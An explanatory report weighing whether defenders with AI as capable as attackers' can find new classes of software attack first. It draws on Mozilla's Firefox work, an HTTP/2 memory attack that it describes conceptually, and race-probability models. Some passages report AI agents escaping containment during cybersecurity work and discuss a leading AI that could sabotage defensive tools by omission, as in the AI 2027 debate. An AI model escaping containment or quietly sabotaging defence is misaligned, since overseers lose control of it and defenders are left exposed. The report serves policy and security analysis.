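# Whether defenders with equally capable AI can find new classes of attack before attackers do

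## What an attack class is and what it means to find one first

Computer security is the practice of stopping people from using a computer system in ways its owner meant to prevent. Attackers and defenders both look for flaws in software and hardware, attackers to break in and defenders to repair the flaws. For decades, the hardest part of that search depended on a small number of human experts. AI systems can now do much of that part by reading a program's code, and both attackers and defenders use them.

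Most of the flaws that attackers and defenders find are familiar kinds of mistakes in new places. Occasionally someone finds a kind of attack that nobody had described before, and it can work against many products at once because their protections weren't designed to stop it. People disagree about whether defenders can find these attacks first when their AI is as capable as the attackers'. Much of the disagreement is about how new a find has to be to count, and what "first" means.

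### Vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone do what its owner meant to prevent. Suppose a photo viewer copies a picture into memory without checking how large the picture is. A file that is larger than it claims to be will overwrite other parts of the memory, and a careful attacker can use this to take control of the program. Official definitions range more widely. NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen in its glossary, from an error in software to "the inability to withstand adversity".

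An exploit is what an attacker uses to take advantage of a vulnerability, in this case the doctored picture. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw, such as making the viewer check the size first. The flaw is a zero-day while the viewer's maker does not know of it or has not yet fixed it. The name means that the maker has had no days to respond.

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. A fuzzer might send a million damaged pictures to an image viewer and keep the ones that crash it. The method finds many bugs, but Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that some parts of Firefox's code are harder to fuzz than others.

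A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program runs with few permissions, so that a break-in stays inside it. Firefox runs each website in its own sandbox. An attacker who takes over the code that draws the page still needs another flaw, in the sandbox itself, to reach the rest of the computer. Layering protections so that an attacker must break each of them is called defence in depth.

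An attack class is a kind of attack with its own mechanism, which can work against many unrelated products. SQL injection, for example, works against any website that builds database commands by pasting in what visitors type, such as a surname, without checking it properly. A visitor who types a fragment of a database command instead can make the database run it.

### Five degrees of novelty

People call very different finds "new", and the arguments about AI go wrong quickly when the differences disappear.

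The smallest step is finding a new instance of a known class. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that found a critical memory corruption flaw in a widely used database engine. The flaw's location was new, but programmers have known about memory corruption, which is also the photo viewer's problem, for decades.

A variant, which is a vulnerability with the same root cause as a known one, is even closer to something already known. It deserves its own step because a searcher can start from the old flaw and look for the same mistake elsewhere, which security people call variant analysis. Stone (2022), of Google's vulnerability-hunting team Project Zero, pairs a 2022 flaw in Atlassian Confluence, a program for shared workplace documents, with a 2021 flaw in the same product. Such pairs are common. Google Project Zero's *A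 Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) found that 6 of the 24 zero-day exploits caught in real attacks in 2020 were closely related to published vulnerabilities, and that for some of them the attacker only had to change a line or two of code.

The next kind of discovery is a new combination of known techniques. *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb* (Luong, Phan and Lam, 2026) describes one that the researchers found with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. HTTP/2 is a protocol that browsers and web servers use to communicate. To save space, it lets the browser send a piece of information (a header) once and then refer to it with a single byte, but the server writes a new copy into memory for every such byte. A sender can therefore use up a lot of the server's memory by sending very little data. HTTP/2 also lets the browser declare that it is not ready to receive an answer,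 and the server cannot free the memory while it waits. Both techniques had been public for about ten years. Together, they let one home computer fill 32 gigabytes of memory on some servers in roughly 20 seconds, and the three researchers know of nobody who had combined them against these servers before.

A new technique within a known class is a new way to start or carry out a familiar kind of attack. In *Can AI do novel security research?*, Kettle (2026) reports AI-generated examples for HTTP request smuggling, a known class in which two servers identify different points as the end of one web request and the start of the next. The examples use new requests to cause this mismatch.

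The most novel kind of finding is a new class, whose mechanism nobody has publicly described before. SQL injection was a new class in the late 1990s, when hackers first wrote about it.

New classes are rare among the attacks that defenders catch. In Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (2022), only two of 58 zero-days stood out as novel, one for the sophistication of its exploit and one for using logic errors to escape a sandbox. Neither description amounts to a new class. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that AI had so far mostly sped up or scaled existing attack methods and had not created new kinds. But these findings cover only attacks that somebody noticed, and an attack of an unknown kind is harder to notice than one that security software is already designed to detect.

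### Where a technique ends and a class begins

People mostly argue about the border between a new technique and a new class, because "mechanism" has no fixed level of detail. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of the mistakes that lead to vulnerabilities, deals with this by using several levels. Its *CWE Glossary* puts "pillars" such as incorrect calculation at the top, followed by "classes", then more specific "base" weaknesses, and finally "variants". A CWE variant is a weakness tied to a particular language or technology, and is unrelated to the variants described above.

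At the class level, the HTTP/2 attack is not new, because it fits MITRE's existing entry "Uncontrolled Resource Consumption". It differs from earlier attacks of this sort at a more specific level. Those attacks stored one large header and referred to it repeatedly, while Luong and colleagues store a nearly empty header and exploit the bookkeeping that the server does for each copy. They write that none of it is completely new, but they also argue that the fault lies in the specification, since five independent servers all shipped it. A fault shared by unrelated products is much of what people mean by a class.

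Kettle faces the same difficulty with shared-parser confusion, an idea from his AI-driven search. He presents it as a new attack concept but acknowledges that it partly overlaps with earlier work on the Apache web server. One could call it an extension of that work, or argue that it is new because the earlier work covered only Apache.

Reference works do not settle such cases. *Software Security v1.0.1*, the software chapter of the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK), does not aim for a complete taxonomy. It treats categories of vulnerability as, in many cases, violations of a partial specification of what the program should do. On that view, a category can only be as exact as the specification behind it. The academic paper *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* (2005) criticizes the inconsistent use of "attacks", "vulnerabilities" and "flaws". *Vulnerability Classes*, from the research guide CVE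 North Stars, uses a textbook's description of a class as a "mental device".

A workable rule is that an attack class is new if nobody had publicly described its mechanism and the mechanism works against unrelated products. People can still bend this rule by describing the mechanism so coarsely that nothing is ever new, or so finely that every trick is. In doubtful cases, it helps to ask whether the checks people already run would have caught the attack.

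### What a name is good for

That test matters because most defence is aimed at weaknesses that already have names. MITRE defines its base weaknesses as those described in enough detail to infer specific methods of detection and prevention. *The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration*, a paper from the list's early days, proposed a common vocabulary partly so that buyers and makers of code-scanning tools could state which weaknesses a given tool covers. Once a class has an entry, somebody can write a scanner for it, teach it to programmers, and forbid the risky pattern in a company's coding rules. An unnamed class has no scanner, training course or rule, even where defenders are careful, because they don't yet know what to check for.

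A partly known attack class can be nearly as bad as an unknown one. After the earlier header attacks, makers of web servers limited the total size of the unpacked headers, but nearly empty headers never trigger that limit. One of the two discoverers of CRIME, a 2012 attack that recovered login cookies from compressed headers, also missed the memory attack when reviewing the replacement compression scheme for Google. The reviewer went back to the review notes in 2026 and had been "too fixated on fighting CRIME" to consider it.

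### Knowing, fixing and installing

A defender can be first by knowing of the class before any attacker does, by having a fix before any attacker strikes, or by already having that fix running on the machines that need it. Only the last protects anybody, and the fix delay, the time between when a flaw is discovered and when users install its fix, can be long.

The HTTP/2 attack shows that all three can happen at different times. Luong and colleagues told the maker of nginx, a popular web server, in April 2026, and nginx shipped a limit on the number of headers the next day. They told the Apache project on 27 May, and an Apache developer wrote a fix within the day, but it had not reached Apache's main release line when they published on 2 June. Microsoft's IIS, Envoy and Cloudflare's Pingora had no patch by then. A search had found more than 880,000 websites that ran one of these servers with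 HTTP/2 switched on, though many were behind delivery networks that are much harder to bring down. As far as anyone can tell, defenders knew about the attack first, and some also had a fix first, but most of the affected machines had yet to receive one when the attack was published.

The researchers published anyway because a fix in public code shows readers what was wrong. They judge that any capable AI model can turn such a change into a working exploit, which is how they themselves established that IIS, Envoy and Pingora were vulnerable. A public fix can therefore let attackers start building an exploit before users have installed it.

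The gap existed before AI. Google (2023) described a series of cases in 2022 in which a component supplier had released a patch but the Android phone manufacturer had not passed it on. The flaws were public, but the owners' only defense was to stop using their phones, so for them a public vulnerability worked just like a zero-day.

### Who counts as a defender

Defenders include at least four groups, which can be first in different senses. Software makers such as Mozilla or Microsoft can search their own code and are usually the only ones who can ship an official patch. Independent researchers such as Kettle can know of a class early but depend on the makers to fix it, and if they publish before every maker is ready, attackers learn of it too. State agencies can warn, coordinate and in some cases order repairs. The organisations that run the systems, such as banks and hospitals, seldom discover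 anything, but a fix protects their systems only if they install it.

In this report, whether someone counts as a defender depends on what they do with the flaw they find. An intelligence service that finds a flaw and keeps it for its own operations is an attacker with respect to that flaw, even if another office of the same government works on defense.

### The question, and two answers to it

When attackers and defenders have equally capable AI, will defenders know of a new attack class, make a fix and get it installed before an attacker uses the class to do harm? "Equally capable" refers only to the AI. The two sides may still differ in money, patience or access to a product's source code.

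One side argues that defenders can find new classes of attack first, at least if they put in the work. Mozilla makes this case most clearly. In April 2026 it released fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that its team had found in Firefox with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model by the AI company Anthropic. Mozilla argues that attackers used to have an advantage because some flaws took months of expert labour to find, and that this advantage shrinks once machines can find them with little labour. It also argues that defects are finite, so defenders can hope to find them all. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier agrees that the technology favours defenders if they can patch and get the patches to users quickly.

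Mozilla, however, does not expect AI to find entirely new classes of vulnerability. Its reasons are that people designed software like Firefox in modules that humans can reason about, and that it has seen AI find no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. It adds that this depends on code staying comprehensible to humans. But the claim is about one carefully built browser, and it is only weakly reassuring that a human could have found the same bugs, since any expert could have found the HTTP/2 attack during the ten years when both halves of it were public.

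The other side answers no, or not soon. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), written by a group of experts convened by the US science academies, starts from the old imbalance that an attacker needs only one vulnerability, while defenders have to secure every entry point. AI can reduce the steps and time an attack takes, but it is harder to speed up testing a patch, coordinating teams and rolling the patch out without breaking anything. The group expects attackers to have the advantage in the near term. Over the longer term, it thinks AI could make defence fundamentally stronger, provided that investment and coordination hold up.

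## The argument that equal AI lets defenders search first

Mozilla's hopes for Firefox are one version of a broader argument. If defenders can run the same AI as attackers, they can search their own systems first and repair what they find, and attackers who search later will find little that still works. For the argument to cover new attack classes as well as familiar mistakes, five premises have to hold:

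1. Defenders have AI as good as the attackers'.
2. Such AI can find attack classes that nobody has named.
3. A defender's search turns up what an attacker's search would.
4. The supply of flaws is finite, and small enough to exhaust.
5. Defenders turn a find into an installed fix before an attacker uses it.

Each premise rules out one way the defender could lose. A defender with weaker AI finds flaws too late. If AI recognises only known kinds of mistake, even a thorough search misses every class not yet identified. If the two sides' searches turn up different flaws, the defender can fix hundreds and still miss the one the attacker found. If the supply of flaws never runs out, the attacker can always find another. Even after the maker fixes a flaw, attackers can still exploit it on every machine that lacks the update.

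### Mozilla's case

Until 2026, Mozilla, like other makers of heavily attacked software, thought that bringing exploits to zero was unrealistic. It tried to make each exploit so expensive that only attackers with nearly unlimited budgets could afford one, and even they would hesitate to waste it. It layered its protections and adopted Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors, but it could not stop all other work to rewrite decades of older C++ code. By reasoning through the source code, expert researchers could find bugs missed by fuzzers, which test software with automatically generated inputs, but there were few such experts and the work was slow.

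The central claim in Mozilla's post is that closing the gap between what machines can find and what people can find helps defenders. Suppose a browser has 1,000 flaws. Fuzzers can easily find 900 of them, but an expert needs three months to find each of the other 100. Finding all 100 would take the defender 25 years of expert labour, while an attacker needs only one and can find it in three months. If a machine can find the last 100 as easily as the others, the defender can remove them all, and the attacker gains nothing by being patient.

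Mozilla thinks AI has closed this gap for Firefox. Its engineers have found no category or complexity of flaw that people can find but Claude Mythos Preview cannot. Mozilla does not rely on the premise about unnamed classes, because it expects no flaws beyond human understanding in software designed for people to understand.

That reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a new attack class can be easy to understand. SQL injection is easy to explain, yet it was still new in the late 1990s. Mozilla also warns, in its footnote on comprehensibility, that if AI-written code outgrows human understanding, its bugs may become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

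Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 fixed bugs as high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page can trigger them, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla bases the high rating on the symptoms of a crash and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit the bug, so its engineers don't have to spend time building an exploit to check. To break into a computer, an attacker would usually have to chain several high-severity bugs to get through the browser's layers of defence.

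The same post describes twelve of the reports, a sample Mozilla calls somewhat arbitrary. They include a 15-year-old bug in the code for one HTML element and a 20-year-old bug in XSLT, a language for transforming documents. Some took remarkable ingenuity to trigger, but the mechanisms are familiar, such as using memory after the program has released it or exploiting two operations that run in an unexpected order. The sample is good evidence that AI can match experts at finding known classes of bug, but it doesn't support the premise that AI can find new ones.

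Schneier agrees with Mozilla on the condition that patches reach users quickly. Mozilla largely takes this premise about fixes for granted. Firefox is a favourable case, because one organisation writes the browser, repairs it and distributes the updates. Even so, Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, partly because some users are slow to update.

### Buterin's endgame

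In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, an AI that has far outgrown human control kills almost everyone in 2030. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI's powers grow enormously in this scenario while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are.

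He argues that the "endgame" in computer security strongly favours defence. In the short term, if only attackers had a superintelligent bug finder, they would find many bugs. Once such tools are openly available, however, developers can run them on every code change before release, so he thinks developers will eventually find all the bugs first. He also cites better sandboxing and a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code where developers use the best techniques. The decline is weak evidence, since it comes from a survey he had an AI research tool compile.

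Buterin allows two exceptions. In software that isn't critical to security, companies will probably use the gains to write more code that does more things. And some flaws arise because human intentions are complicated, and the hard part is working out what people want the program to do. He thinks neither exception applies to whether an attacker can take over "the thing keeping us alive".

The exception for intentions is much larger for new classes of attack. The servers vulnerable to the HTTP/2 memory attack broke an unwritten expectation that a sender of very little data should not be able to fill a machine's memory. A developer can check every change against every known rule and still release this kind of flaw.

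Buterin admits that his view is more optimistic than the mainstream among very smart people in cybersecurity. Part of his argument rests on the assumptions of *AI 2027*, a scenario with 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If those copies can't produce code without such flaws, he says, superintelligence is weaker than the scenario describes. This may be a good reply to *AI 2027*, but it gives little guidance about defenders with the AI of 2026. He also says that defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up.

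### What defenders have besides the model

Even when both sides have the same model, a program's maker has its source code, while an attacker may have only the finished product. This helps a company that keeps its code secret, but Firefox's code is public, so attackers can read it as easily as Mozilla can.

Mozilla's advantage comes more from what it has built around the model. In its early experiments, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read risky code and reported problems, but they raised too many false alarms. In the newer system, Mozilla still tells the model, roughly, that there is a bug in a part of the code and that it should find it and build a test case. But the model can now run its tests and drop any idea it cannot reproduce. Many copies work in parallel, each on one file. Engineers then remove duplicates, judge severity, and write and ship fixes. More than 100 people contributed code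 to the effort. An attacker could build the search part too but doesn't need the rest, so defenders spend more on each flaw.

Defenders can also search code for flaws before releasing it. Mozilla plans to scan each change as it enters the code, and expects this to work at least as well as scanning whole files. If a developer catches a flaw at this stage, attackers never get to exploit it.

Defenders' ability to redesign software matters most against new classes of attack, because a good design can stop attacks that its makers have not thought of. Researchers had sent Mozilla several reports of escapes from Firefox's sandbox by "prototype pollution". In JavaScript, the web's programming language, many objects inherit their behaviour from a shared template called a prototype, so an attacker who alters the template alters all of them at once. Mozilla froze the templates by default instead of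 fixing the reports one by one. The logs of its AI search later recorded many attempts to escape this way that failed against the frozen templates.

In that case, an outside researcher's report still had to come first. Protective layers can also have flaws. One of the twelve published bugs let an attacker escape the inner sandbox that Firefox uses for other companies' code libraries, through a gap in the check on values leaving the sandbox.

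CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that defenders can delay and obstruct intruders. It thinks this could let defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, if AI performs defensive tasks reliably and defenders keep up with the faster discovery of flaws and tactics. It calls that advantage "far from guaranteed".

### What "equally capable" requires

Two sides almost never have exactly the same AI on the same day, so the premise of equal AI depends on how much a small lag matters. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that if every AI's capability grows exponentially, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. If capability doubles every six months and the defender is three months behind, the attacker's AI is about 1.4 times as capable. If the doubling time falls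 to one month, the same three-month lag makes the attacker's AI eight times as capable.

Two searches of Firefox give a rough measure of how much one new generation of models improves vulnerability discovery. In early 2026, Anthropic scanned the browser with Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, and submitted 112 reports over two weeks. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla recognised 22 as vulnerabilities, 14 of them high severity. Mythos Preview then found 271. The two searches are not strictly comparable, since Mozilla had greatly improved its own search system in between.

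The gap is wider in writing exploits. *Failure got cheap*, Vauda's blog post about the costs of AI security research, reports that the newer model produced 181 working exploits for the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, while Opus 4.6 produced 2 in several hundred attempts. A defender one generation behind is therefore not roughly equal to an attacker with the newest model, even if the models are only months apart.

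At present the lag probably helps defenders more often than it hurts them. Many attackers can't get the newest models or can't use them for attacks. They can turn to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them, but these trail the best closed models. Even so, an older model is dangerous when nobody has searched the target. Mozilla found many unknown flaws with Opus 4.6 before it had access to Mythos Preview, and an attacker with an open model of that quality could do the same to software whose makers haven't searched it.

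Refusals by hosted models weaken this argument. Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet technology and policy, describes the guardrails on these models as modestly effective and notes that sophisticated users can run open models without such restrictions. A defender who relies on a hosted model may therefore meet refusals that a skilled attacker avoids. Having the model prove each bug with a working test made Mozilla's search reliable, but a request for such a test looks much like a request for an attack, so the model may refuse it. Attackers and defenders can therefore have equally capable models while only the attackers can use the full capability.

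In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank CNAS, Withers (2025) argues that defenders may not be able to afford the best AI for everything they have to protect. Older security tools cost almost nothing to run once written. The most capable models are expensive to run and do better the longer they run, so a defender's costs grow with the amount of code. An attacker can spend the same budget on a single target.

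According to Vauda, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a search of about 1,000 runs that cost under $20,000. Any serious organisation can pay that once. At that price, searching 5,000 pieces of software to the same depth would cost up to $100 million, while an attacker interested in only one of them would pay up to $20,000.

Falling prices help only in part. Withers notes that the price of a given level of capability has dropped at least tenfold a year since 2020, but developers keep launching their newest models at high prices. Searches as deep as last year's therefore become cheap for everybody, while the deepest searches now possible still have to be rationed. Unlike attackers, defenders can save money by sharing results, since one thorough search of a widely used component can protect everyone who installs the fix. Withers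 thinks that AI tools currently favour defenders on the margin, but gives more space to the possibility that they favour attackers because it would matter so much.

The premise that defenders have equal AI fails if the attacker is itself the most capable AI. Buterin's critics have this case in mind. In *AI 2027*, the leading AI has goals of its own, and its company and government trust it anyway. Kokotajlo (2025), in the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, expects power to be too concentrated by then for a friendly rival to exist. He also fears that a defending AI six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy that the weaker one missed.

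In the same discussion, Abram Demski points out that the defensive tools would themselves come from AI. If the best systems were all on one side, they could fail to produce the tool that mattered, or produce a poor version. Tom Davidson is more hopeful and suggests that staff ask the AI for its 50 most promising defensive projects and compare them with a list drawn up by human experts. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo replies that staff could not agree on whether an omission was sabotage or a reasonable difference in priorities. His reply has some force for computer security, because a reviewer who doesn't know of an attack class can't notice that the AI left it out.

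Nobody has seen anything like the full scenario, but CNAS notes in the summary of *Sovereign Agents* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in summer 2026 that their AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity work. These companies also make the tools defenders use. It is no longer safe to assume that every attacker is a person renting the same model as the defender.

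### Sparse or dense

Mozilla's claim that defects are finite is easy to accept for a program that doesn't change, since it has only so many lines that could contain mistakes. The argument needs the stronger claim that flaws are few enough for removing them to make a difference. Security researchers frame this as whether vulnerabilities are "sparse" or "dense". OODA Loop's *Vulnerabilities, the Search for Buried Treasure, and the US Government* quotes the researcher Dan Geer, who argued that removing one vulnerability from six is a real improvement, but removing one from six thousand has no detectable value.

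Geer and Schneier disagreed about how common security flaws are when the US government was deciding whether to keep the flaws it found or have them fixed. Geer thought flaws were scarce enough for the government to buy and repair them all. Schneier, in his essay *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, thought they were plentiful. If so, he wrote, the US and China will find largely different flaws, and fixing the ones one side finds does little to slow the other. How common flaws are therefore also affects whether a defender would find the same ones as an attacker.

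But Schneier added that some flaws are much easier to find than others. He said that tools that remove whole classes of flaws at once, and coding practices that eliminate the easy ones, greatly improve security.

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, rejects the idea of a manageable supply of vulnerabilities. He starts from the halting problem, a basic result of computer science that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do, including whether they ever reach an insecure state. Spring concludes that nobody can list all the vulnerabilities in a program and that there are always more to find. He recommends that organisations concentrate on distributing patches quickly and building systems that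 survive a break-in.

The theorems rule out a single method that works on every possible program, but they don't show that a particular program has endless flaws. Spring acknowledges that proving a program correct is easier when people develop the program and the proof together. He and Mozilla are also counting different things. One missing check can let an unlimited number of inputs put a program in an insecure state, but Mozilla has to repair the check only once.

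Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, followed OpenBSD through fifteen versions over seven and a half years. About 61 percent of the code at the end of the study had been there from the start, as had 62 percent of the reported flaws. They found strong statistical evidence that reports of these old flaws were declining. In each version's new or altered code, they counted at most 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines, or about one per 30,000 lines, and warned that the figure would rise as more reports came in.

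In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla found the evidence for depletion less convincing. His data could not rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate over long periods. Shi, Zou and colleagues used far more data in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, which covered 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox, up to 2020. They concluded that both had become less vulnerable with time, although today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

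The AI searches of 2026 cast doubt on all such measurements. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was in the code for most of the years that both studies covered, and nobody reported it. Firefox looked increasingly secure up to 2020, and Mozilla was fixing only 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, but it fixed 423 in April 2026. A falling rate of reports shows that one kind of searcher is running out of flaws it can find. A better searcher can then find flaws that the old one could not, as fuzzers and human experts each did before AI.

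To show that the supply of bugs is running out, someone would have to keep searching with the same model and the same effort until the number of new bugs fell towards zero. Mozilla has not reported such a result. Two weeks after calling defects finite, it wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs, though it was pleased with the trajectory.

The evidence from other projects is mixed. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a small and much-studied program for transferring data. In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026) he counted reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16 percent of them were real vulnerabilities. A month later, Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quoted him as receiving more than one report a day, with no end in sight. However, etn.se's *New problem* describes people reporting the same flaw several days in a row, as one would expect if many searchers were working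 through a limited pool of flaws. A reader's comment on Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, predicts that serious reports will become rare again by the end of 2026.

### How the supply refills

Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) takes a position between Geer's and Schneier's. Flaws may be sparse in one program, and researchers can make a specific product such as Chrome secure by studying it intensively. But the world has an enormous amount of code, and developers keep writing more and changing it fast, which brings new flaws.

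Suppose developers add 20 flaws a month to a product, and searchers remove 10 percent of the remaining flaws each month. The total settles at 200, where removals equal additions. Now suppose AI lets developers write three times as much code of the same quality and lets searchers work three times as fast. Developers then add 60 flaws a month, searchers remove 30 percent, and the total still settles at 200. Defenders still gain, because the average flaw lasts a little over three months instead of ten, which gives an attacker less time to find and use it.

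Searching before release changes the result more, because it reduces the number of flaws that reach users. If developers caught nine in ten of the 60 new flaws, the stock would settle at 20. This is why Buterin's endgame is strong for known classes. Real developers may not search that thoroughly, however. Buterin expects companies to use much of the gain to write more code wherever security is not critical, and CSET expects AI to make the digital ecosystem larger and more complex, although it may also reduce the number of network connections that defenders have to watch.

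New attack classes also add vulnerabilities to existing software, even when nobody writes new code. Spring uses a definition of a vulnerability that refers to a security policy, which may be unstated, and he stresses that such policies change over time. The bookkeeping behind the HTTP/2 attack was normal behaviour as far as the servers' makers knew, until Luong and colleagues showed that it was a vulnerability. A team that had removed every flaw it knew how to recognise from one of those servers would still have left this one in place.

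## One way in against all of them

People who expect attackers to win generalise from cases like the HTTP/2 attack. Their argument has five premises:

1. A system is open to several attack classes that nobody has described.
2. An attacker needs only one of them.
3. A defender has to close them all, because nobody can tell in advance which one an attacker will find.
4. The two sides search independently, so either may find a class that the other has missed.
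5. One successful attack does the harm that the defender wants to prevent.

If all five hold, a defender with equal AI has an even chance of finding any one class of attack before attackers do, but a poor chance of finding every class first. Simple arithmetic shows how poor that chance is and what would improve it.

### A race for every class

Suppose the attacker finds a particular undiscovered class of attack at a steady average rate a, and the defender finds it at rate d. If a is one half per year, the attacker needs two years on average. In any short period, the attacker's chance of finding the class is proportional to a and the defender's to d, however long both have been searching. The defender therefore finds it first with probability d/(a + d), which is one half at equal rates and 10/11 if the defender searches ten times as fast.

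To shut the attacker out completely, the defender has to find every one of N classes first. If the races are independent, the chance of that is (d/(a + d))^N. With ten classes and equal rates, it is 1 in 1,024. A defender ten times as fast as the attacker succeeds 39 percent of the time, and a defender a hundred times as fast succeeds 91 percent of the time.

Nobody knows how many undiscovered classes there are, so ten is only an example. To keep the same chance, the defender's speed advantage has to grow about as fast as the number of classes. A defender 100 times as fast as the attacker has a 37 percent chance against 100 classes, about the same as a defender ten times as fast has against ten. If only two classes remain, a defender ten times as fast has an 83 percent chance, and one who is only as fast as the attacker has a 25 percent chance.

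The attackers' rate a is the combined rate of everyone who would use the class to do harm, and d is the combined rate of everyone who would get it fixed. A hundred criminal groups that each search at a hundredth of a software maker's speed are together as fast as the maker.

### Head starts and slow fixes

If defenders have a head start T, during which they can search with a new AI system and attackers cannot, the chance that they have not found a given class by the end of it is e^(−dT), where e is about 2.718. Attackers find the class first only if defenders miss it during the head start and then lose the race. The probability of both is e^(−dT) · a/(a + d).

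Suppose the attacker and defender search at the same rate, and the defender's head start is twice as long as it needs on average to find a class (dT = 2). The attacker then finds any given class first about 7 percent of the time, and the defender has about a 50 percent chance of finding all ten first, compared with 1 in 1,024 without the head start. That chance is 13 percent if the head start is only as long as the average search, and 91 percent if it is four times as long. Searching a hundred times as fast with no head start would give the defender about the same 91 percent chance.

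Slow fixes help the attacker. If users install the fix only after a delay F, the attacker can use the class by finding it at any time before they install it. To shut the attacker out, the defender has to find the class first, which has probability d/(a + d), and the attacker then has to fail to find it during F, which has probability e^(−aF). The attacker therefore gets a usable period with probability 1 − e^(−aF) · d/(a + d).

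The table shows the chance that the defender leaves the attacker no usable period on any of ten classes, if an attacker needs ten months on average to find a class.

| Defender's speed | Instant fix | Three-day delay | One-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the attacker's | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.04% |
| 10 times as fast | 39% | 35% | 14% |
| 100 times as fast | 91% | 82% | 33% |
| Finds every class at once | 100% | 90% | 37% |

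The last row shows that with a one-month delay, even a defender who knew every class from the beginning would keep the attacker out of all ten only 37 percent of the time. Beyond a certain point, searching faster helps the defender very little, while fixing faster still helps a lot. The table also overstates defenders' chances, because it assumes that a fix gives attackers no information. In practice an attacker can work backwards from a public fix, as Luong and colleagues did, and so search much faster during the delay.

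If the defender's head start T is longer than the fix delay F, the delay shortens the effective head start to T − F, and the attacker gets a usable period on a class with probability e^(−d(T−F)) · a/(a + d). In the example with dT = 2, a fix delay half as long as the head start cuts the chance that the attacker gets no usable period on any of the ten classes from 50 percent to 13 percent.

If AI speeds up both sides by the same factor, d/(a + d) doesn't change, but it matters more who gets the model first and how long users take to update. Suppose both sides need ten months on average to find a class, and better AI cuts this to one month. With a one-month fix delay and no head start, the attacker's chance of a usable period on a given class rises from 55 to 82 percent. If defenders instead have a one-month head start and fix instantly, the attacker's chance of finding the class first falls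 from 45 to 18 percent.

An attacker who finds a class first also has less time to use it in the fast case. The defender takes another ten months on average to find the class in the slow case, and one month in the fast case. With a month added for the fix, the usable period shrinks from eleven months to two. This helps defenders if attackers need time to plan and carry out an operation, but hardly helps if a finished attack takes an afternoon.

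### Paddy and Brian

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson gave the best-known worked example of the attacker's advantage. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to steal a list of informers from a British Army computer. Brian, who works for the British Army, must find the computer's flaws first. Anderson supposes that a product as large as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which a tester would find once in a billion hours on average. A tester therefore finds a bug about every thousand hours.

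Paddy has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, and his side tests for 10 million hours a year. After a year Paddy has found one bug. Anderson writes that Brian has found 100,000, with only a 10 percent chance that Paddy's bug is among them. But under Anderson's assumptions, testing finds one bug per thousand hours, so Brian would have found 10,000 bugs and the chance would be 1 percent. This correction strengthens Anderson's conclusion.

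The race model leads to the same conclusion over a longer period. Brian searches 10,000 times as fast as Paddy, so he has a 99.99 percent chance of finding any particular bug first. But if there are a million bugs, Paddy will still find about a hundred of them first. He finds these at roughly one a year, so he would keep finding them for about a century.

Anderson considered three ways defenders might overcome this disadvantage. The first is that perhaps only 1 percent of the bugs matter for security, but then Paddy, the attacker, would need only about a hundred helpers, or a grey market where he could swap finds with other groups. The second is that one fix might remove many bugs together, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) stops every stack overflow, a common memory error. The third is that designers could make the security-critical part of the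 system small enough for testers to find all its bugs. Anderson thought this unlikely in the near future because it would make applications harder to write, which would put developers off the platform.

The compiler example is the most relevant to new attack classes. Paddy's advantage comes from the number of bugs, and Anderson says that it lasts only while there are enough of them "to do statistics". Defenders who remove a whole class eliminate thousands of bugs with one change. A contest over classes therefore has a much smaller N than a contest over bugs, and the table above describes it better than the Paddy and Brian example does. But defenders can't write the compiler change until they have identified the class, so an attacker using a class they haven't identified can still exploit any instance of it.

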